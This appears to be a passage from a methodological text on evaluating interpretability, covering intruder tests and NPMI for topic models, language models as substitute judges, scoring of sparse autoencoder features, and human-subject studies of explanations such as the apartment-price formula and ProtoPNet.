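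Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a study of clusters, the plan should fix the number of participants, the statistical model, and the rules for excluding people who fail a comprehension check. It should also specify how the researcher will choose the clusters and recipes, and how many times each model will run. Rerunning LDA until its clusters look right is acceptable if the plan defines "right" and the same rule applies to the other model.

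The plan should also name one main outcome. The recipe experiment measured accuracy, time and preference. If three outcomes are independent and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 14%, and a researcher could then present that one as the purpose of the study. Kim and her co-authors reported all three outcomes, including the two that showed no significant difference, so readers can see that accuracy was one of three measures.

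## Intruder tests and automated substitutes for human judges

In the recipe experiment, people used an explanation to place a new dish in a cluster. An intruder test measures something more basic: whether people think the things a model has grouped together belong together. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). Until then, most researchers had printed a few topics or asserted that their topics made sense.

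### Finding what doesn't belong

In *word intrusion*, the researcher takes the five most probable words in a topic, adds an intruder, and shuffles the list. The intruder must be improbable in this topic, so that it doesn't fit by accident. It must also be probable in some other topic, or people could spot it just because it is rare.

In Chang and colleagues' example, most people quickly pick "apple" as the word that doesn't belong in dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow. With car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire, they can only guess. Similarly, a cook would spot vanilla as the intruder among chili powder, cumin, beans, tomato and onion, but would struggle to identify butter as the intruder among salt, oil, water, flour and onion.

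The score for a topic is its *model precision*:

number of participants who choose the intruder / number of participants.

Guessing gives a precision of about 0.17. One topic in the study consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's words for the topic, so the topic's precision was at most 0.125. Eight people give only a rough score for a single topic. If 80% of all possible participants would find an intruder, the standard error with eight is 14 percentage points.

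*Topic intrusion* tests whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. Participants read a document's title and first few sentences, then see four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and the fourth is a random one that the model considers improbable. The score is the *topic log odds*,

(1/S) Σ [ln θ(intruder) − ln θ(chosen topic)],

where S is the number of participants, the sum runs over them, and θ is the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic. Someone who finds the intruder contributes zero, and someone who picks a topic the model thought important contributes a large negative number.

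Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10% to a document's top three topics, and 0.1% to the intruder. Six of eight people find the intruder, one picks the 25% topic and one picks the 10% topic. The score is (−5.5 − 4.6)/8, or about −1.3. If the model had given the intruder 0.01% instead, the same eight answers would score −1.8. Comparisons between models therefore depend partly on how close to zero each model's probabilities are for unlikely topics.

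### Better fit, worse topics

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed proper nouns, because participants in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge. They also set aside a fifth of the documents and measured the probability each model assigned to the words in them, which was the usual test of a topic model.

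The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it made each word about 4% more probable than LDA did. But people did worst with its topics on both tasks, while LDA usually had the best model precision. Models that predicted better tended to have lower model precision. Chang and colleagues suggest that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

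The test itself may partly explain the correlated model's poor result. If two of its topics are closely related, an intruder word taken from one may fit quite well in the other. It is therefore uncertain how much of the poor result is due to the topics themselves, but the study is still good evidence that researchers can't use statistical fit to measure whether topics make sense.

A topic can pass an intruder test without being informative. Salt, pepper, oil, garlic and onion look coherent when the intruder is vanilla, but they would describe almost any savoury cluster. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) adds a second human task, Topic Word Mixing, to measure how distinct topics are from one another. According to the paper, researchers had previously measured this only with automated scores.

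### Scores based on how often words occur together

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers looked for a formula that would predict the results. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / (−ln P(a, b)),

where P(a) is the share of text passages that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both. A topic's score combines the values for every pair of its top words. The researcher counts the words in a reference corpus, a large collection of text such as Wikipedia.

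In this example, the reference corpus is 1,000 recipes:

| Pair | Recipes with the first | With the second | With both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chili powder, cumin | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0.86 |
| Salt, pepper | 800 | 700 | 600 | 0.14 |
| Kombu, bonito flakes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The score is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither ever occurs without the other. Chili powder and cumin score high, as they should. But two Japanese ingredients that many cooks have never used score highest, and salt and pepper, which people commonly associate, score close to 0.

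Lau and colleagues found in 2014 that NPMI agreed with human scores, particularly when they averaged the scores over all of a model's topics. Researchers then largely stopped using human judges. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers on topic models built with neural networks. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation, and only ten specified the reference corpus used to calculate the score.

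The 2014 result came from older models. A neural topic model may start from numerical representations of words that already encode which words occur together, so it could score well on NPMI without describing the documents any better.

### Differences that people don't see

Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They tried the same number of settings for each model and chose the version of each with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people then judged each topic by looking for an intruder and by rating how related the words were on a three-point scale.

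D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI score, followed by LDA. People found intruders somewhat more easily in D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. The human scores differed much less between models than the NPMI scores did. Across individual topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

To find out how often NPMI would mislead a researcher, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. When the sets' NPMI scores differed significantly, their human scores did not differ meaningfully in 31–48% of cases, depending on the task and corpus. The lowest rate for any formula was 19%. There may therefore be a fair chance that readers would not notice a significant gain in coherence reported in a paper.

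NPMI tends to favour obscure topics, as the recipe example suggests. Participants said they knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only about 70% for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic, made up of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "outst", had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A topic about New York's city government had an NPMI of only 0.09, yet every participant found its intruder. Leaving out people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models.

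The human test is also limited because strangers judge whether a topic makes sense without its context, which can differ from whether it makes sense to the people who will use it. Only 23% of participants found the intruder in an LDA topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks". These words come from property listings, which the newspaper printed regularly, so the model had found a real type of document. Someone who knew the archive would probably have recognized it.

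### Language models in place of participants

Researchers now often give the same tasks to a language model. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a new topic model, used GPT-4 to rate topics and find intruders, and reports that its own topics received the highest ratings. Hoyle and Boyd-Graber describe the evidence for prompting language models this way as mixed. In some cases, the older co-occurrence formulas agreed with people more closely than the language models did.

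In another design, the judge sees a document and decides which of two topic models' topics describe it better. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) turns many such choices into a ranking of models and reports strong agreement between the language model's ranking and one based on human choices. This supports using the judge to rank whole models, but it doesn't show that the judge can pick out the bad topics within a model, which is harder because there is less information about each topic.

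*ProxAnn*, the test of document clusters mentioned earlier, provides the most detailed comparison for topics. Participants read seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster and write a label. They then rate from 1 to 5 how well each of seven further documents fits the label, and rank those documents by how representative they are. The language model does the same, but ranks the documents by comparing them in pairs.

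Hoyle and Boyd-Graber first checked that the task was clear. On clusters made from Wikipedia's own categories, people's ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the topic models' clusters, alpha was 0.55–0.71 for Wikipedia but only 0.31–0.37 for summaries of US congressional bills.

They then estimated the probability that a language model agrees with the other participants at least as well as a randomly chosen participant does. For ratings of single documents, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.67 for five of the six language models. For the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, it was only 0.22 on Wikipedia and 0.30 on the bills. Describing the judge only as "a language model" is therefore too vague, because the choice of model can decide whether the method works.

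The more important use is to rank topics from good to bad. The table shows how well several scores reproduced the ranking from people's ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.5 means the two rankings agree on three-quarters of all pairs of topics.

| Score | Wikipedia | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 |
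| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| One person, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.09 |

With 24 topics per dataset, each figure is uncertain by at least about 0.1. NPMI did not help. The language models did roughly as well as one person, which is how Hoyle and Boyd-Graber justify using them. But one person's ranking of the bills was almost unrelated to everyone else's, so matching one person is a low standard for that dataset.

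They acknowledge that their judge replaces only one participant. When several people disagree about a cluster, it is often too broad or mixes several themes, but a single judge's answer can't reveal such disagreement.

### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

As described earlier, one language model usually describes each feature of a sparse autoencoder, and a second checks how well the description predicts where the feature is active. The second model can do this in several ways:

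- In *simulation*, it predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In *detection*, it decides whether a passage activates the feature at all.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared fuzzing, simulation and detection scores with human scores. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

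A low score can mean that the feature is confusing or that the first model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by returning to the intruder test. The judge sees five short passages. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth doesn't activate it. The test uses no written description, so a feature can pass even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

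Paulo and Belrose did the human version of the test themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time in passages where the feature was most active. Their accuracy on each feature correlated at 0.84 with Claude Sonnet 3.5's, but at only 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B's. The agreement with Claude is close by the standards of the field, and the humans and models did the same task. However, two researchers who study such features are unusual participants, and most features had only 10 to 20 human trials.

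A high score on any of these tests can hide several problems. One is that the judge may be responding to a superficial cue. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran 5,640 intruder trials on features from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The language model judge was right in 34.3% of trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 features that passed with the language model also passed with the rule. So the test mostly detected a preference for particular amino acids. The rule is the same control as the word-counting program suggested for recipes, and it takes almost no compute to run.

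Predicting when a feature is active also doesn't show what the feature does inside the model. Paulo and Belrose report that in other work they replaced real activations with ones predicted from descriptions, to see whether the language model would still perform well. The results were mostly negative. Descriptions can also score well even for a network that has learned nothing, as the random baselines showed.

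The scores can also change when nothing about the feature has changed. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models while varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

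where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature repeatedly. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and a value near 0 means that its score on one occasion is no guide to its score on the next.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the descriptions | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
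| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Each table cell gives the values for the smaller language model first, then the larger one. With a new random sample of passages, individual features' simulation scores were essentially unrelated to their earlier scores. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten highest-scoring in another. The average over all features changed much less, so a researcher who looked only at averages wouldn't notice that the individual scores were unstable.

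Fuzzing correlated best with people in the 2024 comparison, but its scores were unstable even when only the wording of a description changed. Both results can be true, because a judge may agree with people about one description, and both may score a paraphrase of it differently from the original.

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the procedure explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on the smaller model, the choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore come mainly from differences in procedure. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether the scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still measure the wrong thing.

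### What a correlation of 0.497 means

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a program called Obj-Disco. Developers often train a language model by rewarding it for responses that a scoring program prefers, but the reward is a single number, and developers can't tell from it which behaviour it encourages. Obj-Disco compares responses from successive stages of training and proposes plain-language objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

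An objective is useful only if people would apply it in the same way as the program. Obj-Disco checks this with two language models instead of people. The models score responses against the objective, and the program accepts the objective if their average score is within 0.15 of the program's on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the two models, GPT-4o mini, also normally produces the program's own scores, so the check partly compares GPT-4o mini with itself.

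Chen and colleagues recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk to validate the check. Participants read an objective, a scoring guide and some examples, then rated a response. Their 400 ratings correlated with the language model's ratings at 0.497 (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that their check "does partially capture" interpretability but could be improved.

The size of the correlation is more informative than the small p-value, which only rules out the possibility that the two sets of ratings are unrelated, something nobody would have expected. The square of the correlation is 0.25, so the model's ratings account for about a quarter of the variance in people's ratings. If both sets of ratings follow a normal distribution, the model and a person will put two randomly chosen responses in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This could be enough to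 screen out hopeless objectives, but it is far too little to replace a person's rating of a particular response.

If the 400 ratings were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.57. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each person gave around 27 ratings.

We would also need to know how well people agree with one another, which Chen and colleagues don't report alongside the correlation. If two people's ratings of the same responses have a correlation of 0.5, even a judge whose ratings always matched the average opinion could reach a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with individual ratings. A result of 0.497 would then imply a correlation of about 0.70 with the average opinion, which is respectable. If people's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the ceiling is 0.95 and 0.497 is a poor result.

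Correlation also ignores constant differences. If the model rated every response three points out of ten higher than people did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the gap would be about twice what Obj-Disco allows. Measuring the average absolute difference between human and model ratings would have tested the program's criterion directly.

Finally, a single figure for all objectives can hide large differences between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and automated ratings of language models' behaviour on 300 samples. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but 0.14 for deference. When the ratings were averaged over all the samples from each language model, the correlation for guardedness rose to 0.78. An automated judge may therefore be adequate for comparing language models' averages, poor for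 rating single responses, and nearly useless for one of the traits.

Chen and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which 20 people saw examples of how responses had changed during training and tried to pick the right objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with examples chosen by Obj-Disco and 25.5% of the time with random examples, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

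### When a substitute is defensible

Researchers should validate an automated judge against people on the same task and the same kind of data. NPMI scores were consistent with human judgments on older topic models but were misleading on newer ones. ProxAnn's judges were tuned on Wikipedia, and most of them ranked topics less well on the bills. Researchers should also check the judge again whenever they change the language model or prompt, since Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the other models. They should report how well people agree with each other alongside how well the judge agrees with people.

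An automated judge that does better than people is also a poor substitute for human judges. If a language model recognizes a topic made up of stock-market abbreviations that most readers can't follow, that doesn't show the topic is interpretable to those readers.

Even a well-validated automated judge is safer for screening models than for supporting the final claim, because researchers who select models by a score tend to find ones that score well because of its weaknesses. Hoyle and colleagues selected their models by NPMI, and the top-scoring model had the most obscure words. A score that agreed with people's judgments before such a selection may no longer do so afterward.

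Cost is a weak reason to leave human judges out of topic model evaluations. Hoyle and colleagues paid $3 for each intruder survey. If each participant judges 40 topics and each topic needs 15 judgements, testing three models with 50 topics each costs about $170. At the same rate, testing an autoencoder with 73,728 features would cost about $83,000, so automated screening makes sense there.

People can then check a sample, which must include features the judge rejected. Suppose the judge passes 60% of all features, and people find 40 of 50 passed features and 10 of 50 rejected ones understandable. The estimated share of understandable features is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. Showing people 100 randomly chosen features without using the judge would give an interval of about 10 points either way. The judge makes the estimate slightly more precise,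 but the evidence that people understand the features comes from the 100 human judgements.

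## Testing whether people understand predictions

The recipe experiment used only recipes that the model had clustered correctly, so it couldn't show whether people notice a model's mistakes. Other studies have tested this with models that predict a label or a number, whose mistakes researchers can easily identify. The results have been less encouraging than those for clusters.

### Four tasks

Suppose a program sorts recipes into desserts and main courses with this list, and stops at the first rule that applies:

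1. If the recipe contains chocolate, predict dessert.
2. Otherwise, if it contains more than 100 grams of sugar, predict dessert.
3. Otherwise, predict main course.

A researcher could use the list in four kinds of task:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What will the model predict for chicken mole, which has chocolate in its sauce? | Dessert |
| Changed input | What will it predict for very sweet brownies if the cook leaves out the chocolate? | Still dessert, because of the sugar |
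| Spotting errors | The model predicts "dessert" for chicken mole. Is that right? | No |
| Rating | How clear are the rules, from 1 to 5? | None |

Someone who applies the rules mechanically will get the forward simulation right, but may accept "dessert" for the chicken because a rule supports it. A cook who ignores the rules will spot that mistake, but will get the forward simulation wrong by answering "main course". A participant who reads only the rule that applied to the brownies may think that removing the chocolate would change the prediction to "main course". All three could honestly rate the rules 5 out of 5 for clarity.

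### What makes rules slow to read

Lakkaraju and colleagues argued in 2016 that people can easily use a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules, because they only have to find the rule that applies and take its output. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018) cites this argument and tests which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Almost every increase in complexity lengthened response times, but extra lines and new concepts lengthened them much more than repeated use of the same variable.

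A related paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), separates two ways in which a decision set can grow. Adding cases makes it longer, and making the cases more complicated makes each line wider. The experiment also varied what the paper calls cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions that may occur in several rules. For example, a set of recipe rules might mention "flour and egg and milk" three times. The rules could spell out the combination each time or define it once as "batter". The paper predicted that names would save time because they replace long clauses, although the reader then has another idea to process. The large effect of new concepts in the 2018 results suggests that this extra idea can slow readers down.

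Counting conditions is a poor way to compare rule sets, because two sets with the same number of conditions may take very different amounts of time to use. Response time is also an incomplete measure. It doesn't show whether the answers were correct, and speed matters more to a nurse in an emergency department than to an auditor checking a loan decision.

### A formula that people could follow but not correct

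Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Its simpler version was

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

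Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either these two features or eight, which made four groups. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight features of each one. The rounded predictions were the same in the four groups with a model, except for one apartment. Unlike in most studies of interpretability, differences between these four groups therefore come almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

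In the first experiment, 1,250 participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Each participant therefore completed both a forward simulation task and a realistic decision task.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. A transparent model can evidently be so complicated that people predict its output better from examples without seeing its formula.

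Understanding the simple formula didn't make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from its predictions about as much as other participants' estimates differed from those of the opaque eight-feature model. Participants with a model were more accurate than people without one, but would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions.

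The last two apartments were meant to expose the model's weakness. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it gives $1,516,000. Participants who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who didn't (p = 0.003). The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people who had one.

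The second experiment, with 750 people, used prices divided by ten in case the cost of living in Manhattan had confused participants. The results were much the same.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

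Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,500,000 and changes their estimate to $1,200,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weights for the simple formula and the opaque eight-feature model did not differ significantly. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. One is information overload, in which the numbers in the formula distract people from noticing that an apartment is odd. Participants in the third experiment had already looked at each apartment without that distraction. The other is anchoring, in which an earlier number influences a later estimate. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could work out its high prediction before they estimated the price.

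The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction. Seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting errors, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

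This fits the overload explanation, but the warning came close to telling people to disagree with the model, so both groups may simply have done as they were told. The researchers designed the unusual cases themselves, but outside an experiment, somebody would need a way to detect them.

The researchers had designed the test apartments by reading the model's formula. They could see from the large weight on bathrooms where the model would fail, and they acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped people who examined the whole model for weaknesses, but not people who judged one apartment after another. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule were also examining a model for weaknesses, so their success doesn't conflict with the participants' failure.

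The experiments used one type of model, one neighbourhood and very few unusual apartments. The participants also weren't specialists, and an estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms without a warning.

### Prototypes and wrong predictions

ProtoPNet is meant to let people check a prediction by comparing parts of pictures. In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each on ProtoPNet and three other methods. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the photograph contains something similar. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heat map. GradCAM, a post-hoc method, also produces a heat map.

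In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the correct one. Most of the studies used bird species, and the researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

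| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

For every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. However, they did not include a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. People with no information may also lean towards answering "correct", so it is unclear how much of the trust came from the explanations. The ProtoPNet figure of 53.6% has a 95% interval of about 44% to 64%, so it is consistent with random guessing.

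The difference between the first two columns is more informative because it measures how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. It is about 20 percentage points for ProtoPNet, 18 for BagNet, 5 for GradCAM and 3 for ProtoTree.

Even 20 points may not be enough to be useful. If p is the share of predictions that are right, a is the share of right predictions that people accept, and r is the share of wrong predictions that they reject, the share of correct judgements is

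pa + (1 − p)r.

If a model is right 80% of the time, the ProtoPNet figures imply that people's judgements of its predictions would be correct in 0.8 × 0.732 + 0.2 × 0.464, or about 68%, of cases. Someone who accepted every prediction would be correct in 80%. At these rates, checking the explanations is more accurate than accepting everything only if the model is right less than about 63% of the time. People who knew that a model was usually right might reject fewer of its predictions, so the calculation may underestimate their accuracy in real use.

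GradCAM did best when participants chose from four explanations but did poorly when they saw only one. People who see four heat maps can compare them and look for the most convincing, which they can't do with a single map. Participants also had to say which of the four options the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, GradCAM helped them identify its prediction, which they did 53.6% of the time, but it barely helped them identify the correct species, which they did 26.4% of the time, close to guessing.

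The comparison of pictures is a more likely cause of ProtoTree's low scores than confusion about decision trees, since participants got 86.5% right on a question about a simple tree. People's ratings of how similar two image parts looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a resemblance that people can see. For ProtoPNet the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant. These are much weaker evidence, because their p-values imply that each came from only about ten data points.

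*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to several parts of this design. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. They also saw the prototypes sorted by class, without the similarity scores that the network uses to make its prediction.

The objection about the scores is reasonable, because a participant who sees ten pairs of image parts without scores can't tell which pairs decided the result. But Sunnie Kim and colleagues removed such details after pilot studies. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to reach a prediction. This overwhelmed people in the pilot, so participants in the main study made only the last two decisions. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations. The complete ones wouldn't necessarily do better, since people struggled to use them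 at all.

Concept models explain predictions with named concepts instead of picture comparisons. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) extracts concepts from an existing image network and uses language models to name them. The resulting model represents each image as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Its average accuracy on 11 datasets was 86.97%, against 87.38% for a linear classifier using the network's full representation. Gong and colleagues also cite a human evaluation as evidence of better interpretability.

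In a changed-input task for a model like this, participants would say what happens to the prediction if one concept is removed. They should also look at new photographs and predict which concepts will score highly. The language model names each concept by summarizing the images in which it is strongest, so the name may not fit other images. A person could therefore fully understand the list of concepts and still misjudge what the model will do with a photograph.

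### Curves for bicycle rentals

An additive model without pairs of features can't capture the difference between 8 am on a working day, when commuters rent bicycles, and 8 am on a day off. If the model includes pairs, a reader may have to combine one curve and seven heat maps to see the effect of the hour.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise called CALM, in which a feature has several curves, each with a condition for when it applies. In the paper's example, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off.

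Twenty-five people used both CALM's curves and the heat maps of an additive model with pairwise interactions to answer questions about how the prediction would change if the hour changed. They were right 54% of the time with the curves and 34% with the heat maps (p < 0.05), and they found the curves easier to use.

Each display had two questions, and the published percentages correspond to 27 correct answers out of 50 with the curves and 17 out of 50 with the heat maps. Seven of the ten additional correct answers came from one question, which asked how long it takes for the hour to lower the prediction by 50 rentals. Ten people answered it correctly with the curves and three with the heat maps. As in the recipe experiment, the result may depend heavily on the choice of questions.

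The paper also warns that everyone used CALM first. They had five warm-up questions on a practice model before CALM, but no practice model for the heat maps. Practice and tiredness would both favour CALM, but participants could also have learned something about rentals from the curves that helped them with the heat maps. Unfamiliarity with heat maps is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert had a similar gap. They answered 17 of 26 questions correctly with CALM and 8 with the heat maps.

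CALM's accuracy was between that of a standard additive model and that of an additive model with pairs. Across 24 datasets, it beat the standard model on 11 and tied on 13. It beat the model with pairs on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. The paper counts two models as tied if the difference in their average accuracy is no larger than the standard deviation across five splits of the data. Its claim that CALM never does worse than a standard additive model is therefore weaker than a claim of performance retention. On the SPECTF dataset, for instance, it counts CALM's accuracy of 86.5% as a tie with the standard model's 89.4%.

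For the bicycle data, the paper reports a root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake:

| Model | Error in rentals |
|---|---|
| Standard additive model | 100 |
| CALM, two curves for the hour | 74 |
| CALM, four curves | 62 |
| CALM, eight curves | 57 |
| Additive model with pairs | 55 |
| Boosted trees | 39 |

More curves make CALM more accurate, but the paper says that eight are too many to read at a glance. A researcher should therefore report accuracy and understanding for the same version of a model. Reporting the error of the eight-curve version alongside a user study of the two-curve version would be misleading.

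### A decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man

This problem is more serious in Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), *ReShap*. They trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play video games. The tree for Ms. Pac-Man scored almost exactly as well as the network it imitated. In the user study, 50 people worked out which move a tree would choose in four situations, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. But the game score comes from the full tree. Qian and colleagues cite a printed tree as the basis for the questions, and that tree has only three levels. Even perfect answers wouldn't show that people can follow the tree that plays well.

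Another difficulty is that the features are 16 numbers with no stated meaning, which a neural network computes from the screen. In one worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, less than 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, less than 20.08, so the reader goes left again and arrives at "action 7". The task is a forward simulation in the strict sense, but it mostly tests whether people can compare two numbers, which someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could do.

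The published questions also don't seem to match the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the tree starts with feature 13. Either the study used another tree or the paper leaves out information that participants needed.

Participants saw no other type of model, so the study can't show that the tree is easier to understand than an alternative. Qian and colleagues list such comparisons as future work. They also trained trees for a game about landing a spacecraft, whose features include speed and angle. That game would allow a better study, because people could judge whether it makes sense to fire the main engine when the craft is falling quickly, and so look for mistakes as well as follow the branches.

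### Why the results conflict

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on ratings or on proxy tasks, which are simplified substitutes for real decisions. Forward simulation is a common proxy task, but it might fail to predict how people decide. People have to study the explanation to guess a model's output, but they can skim or ignore it when they are making a decision and can already see the output. They also need to know whether the output is right, and a clear explanation of a wrong output may not tell them. In the first apartment experiment, the simple formula made people much better at predicting the model but didn't noticeably improve their own price estimates.

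The studies also differ in what they compare:

| Study | Comparison | What a higher score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Apartments | Same predictions without the formula | Showing the formula helps |
| Birds | Guessing | The explanation contains some useful information |
| Bicycle rentals | Another model with another display | One model and its display are easier to use than the other |
| Ms. Pac-Man | None | People can follow this tree |

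Guessing is the easiest comparison to beat. ProtoTree's 33.8% is significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing, but people might have done better with an ordinary photograph of each species and no explanation. The bicycle study used a more demanding comparison, but it changed both the model and the display. Because the correct answers depended on the model, one set of questions may have been harder than the other.

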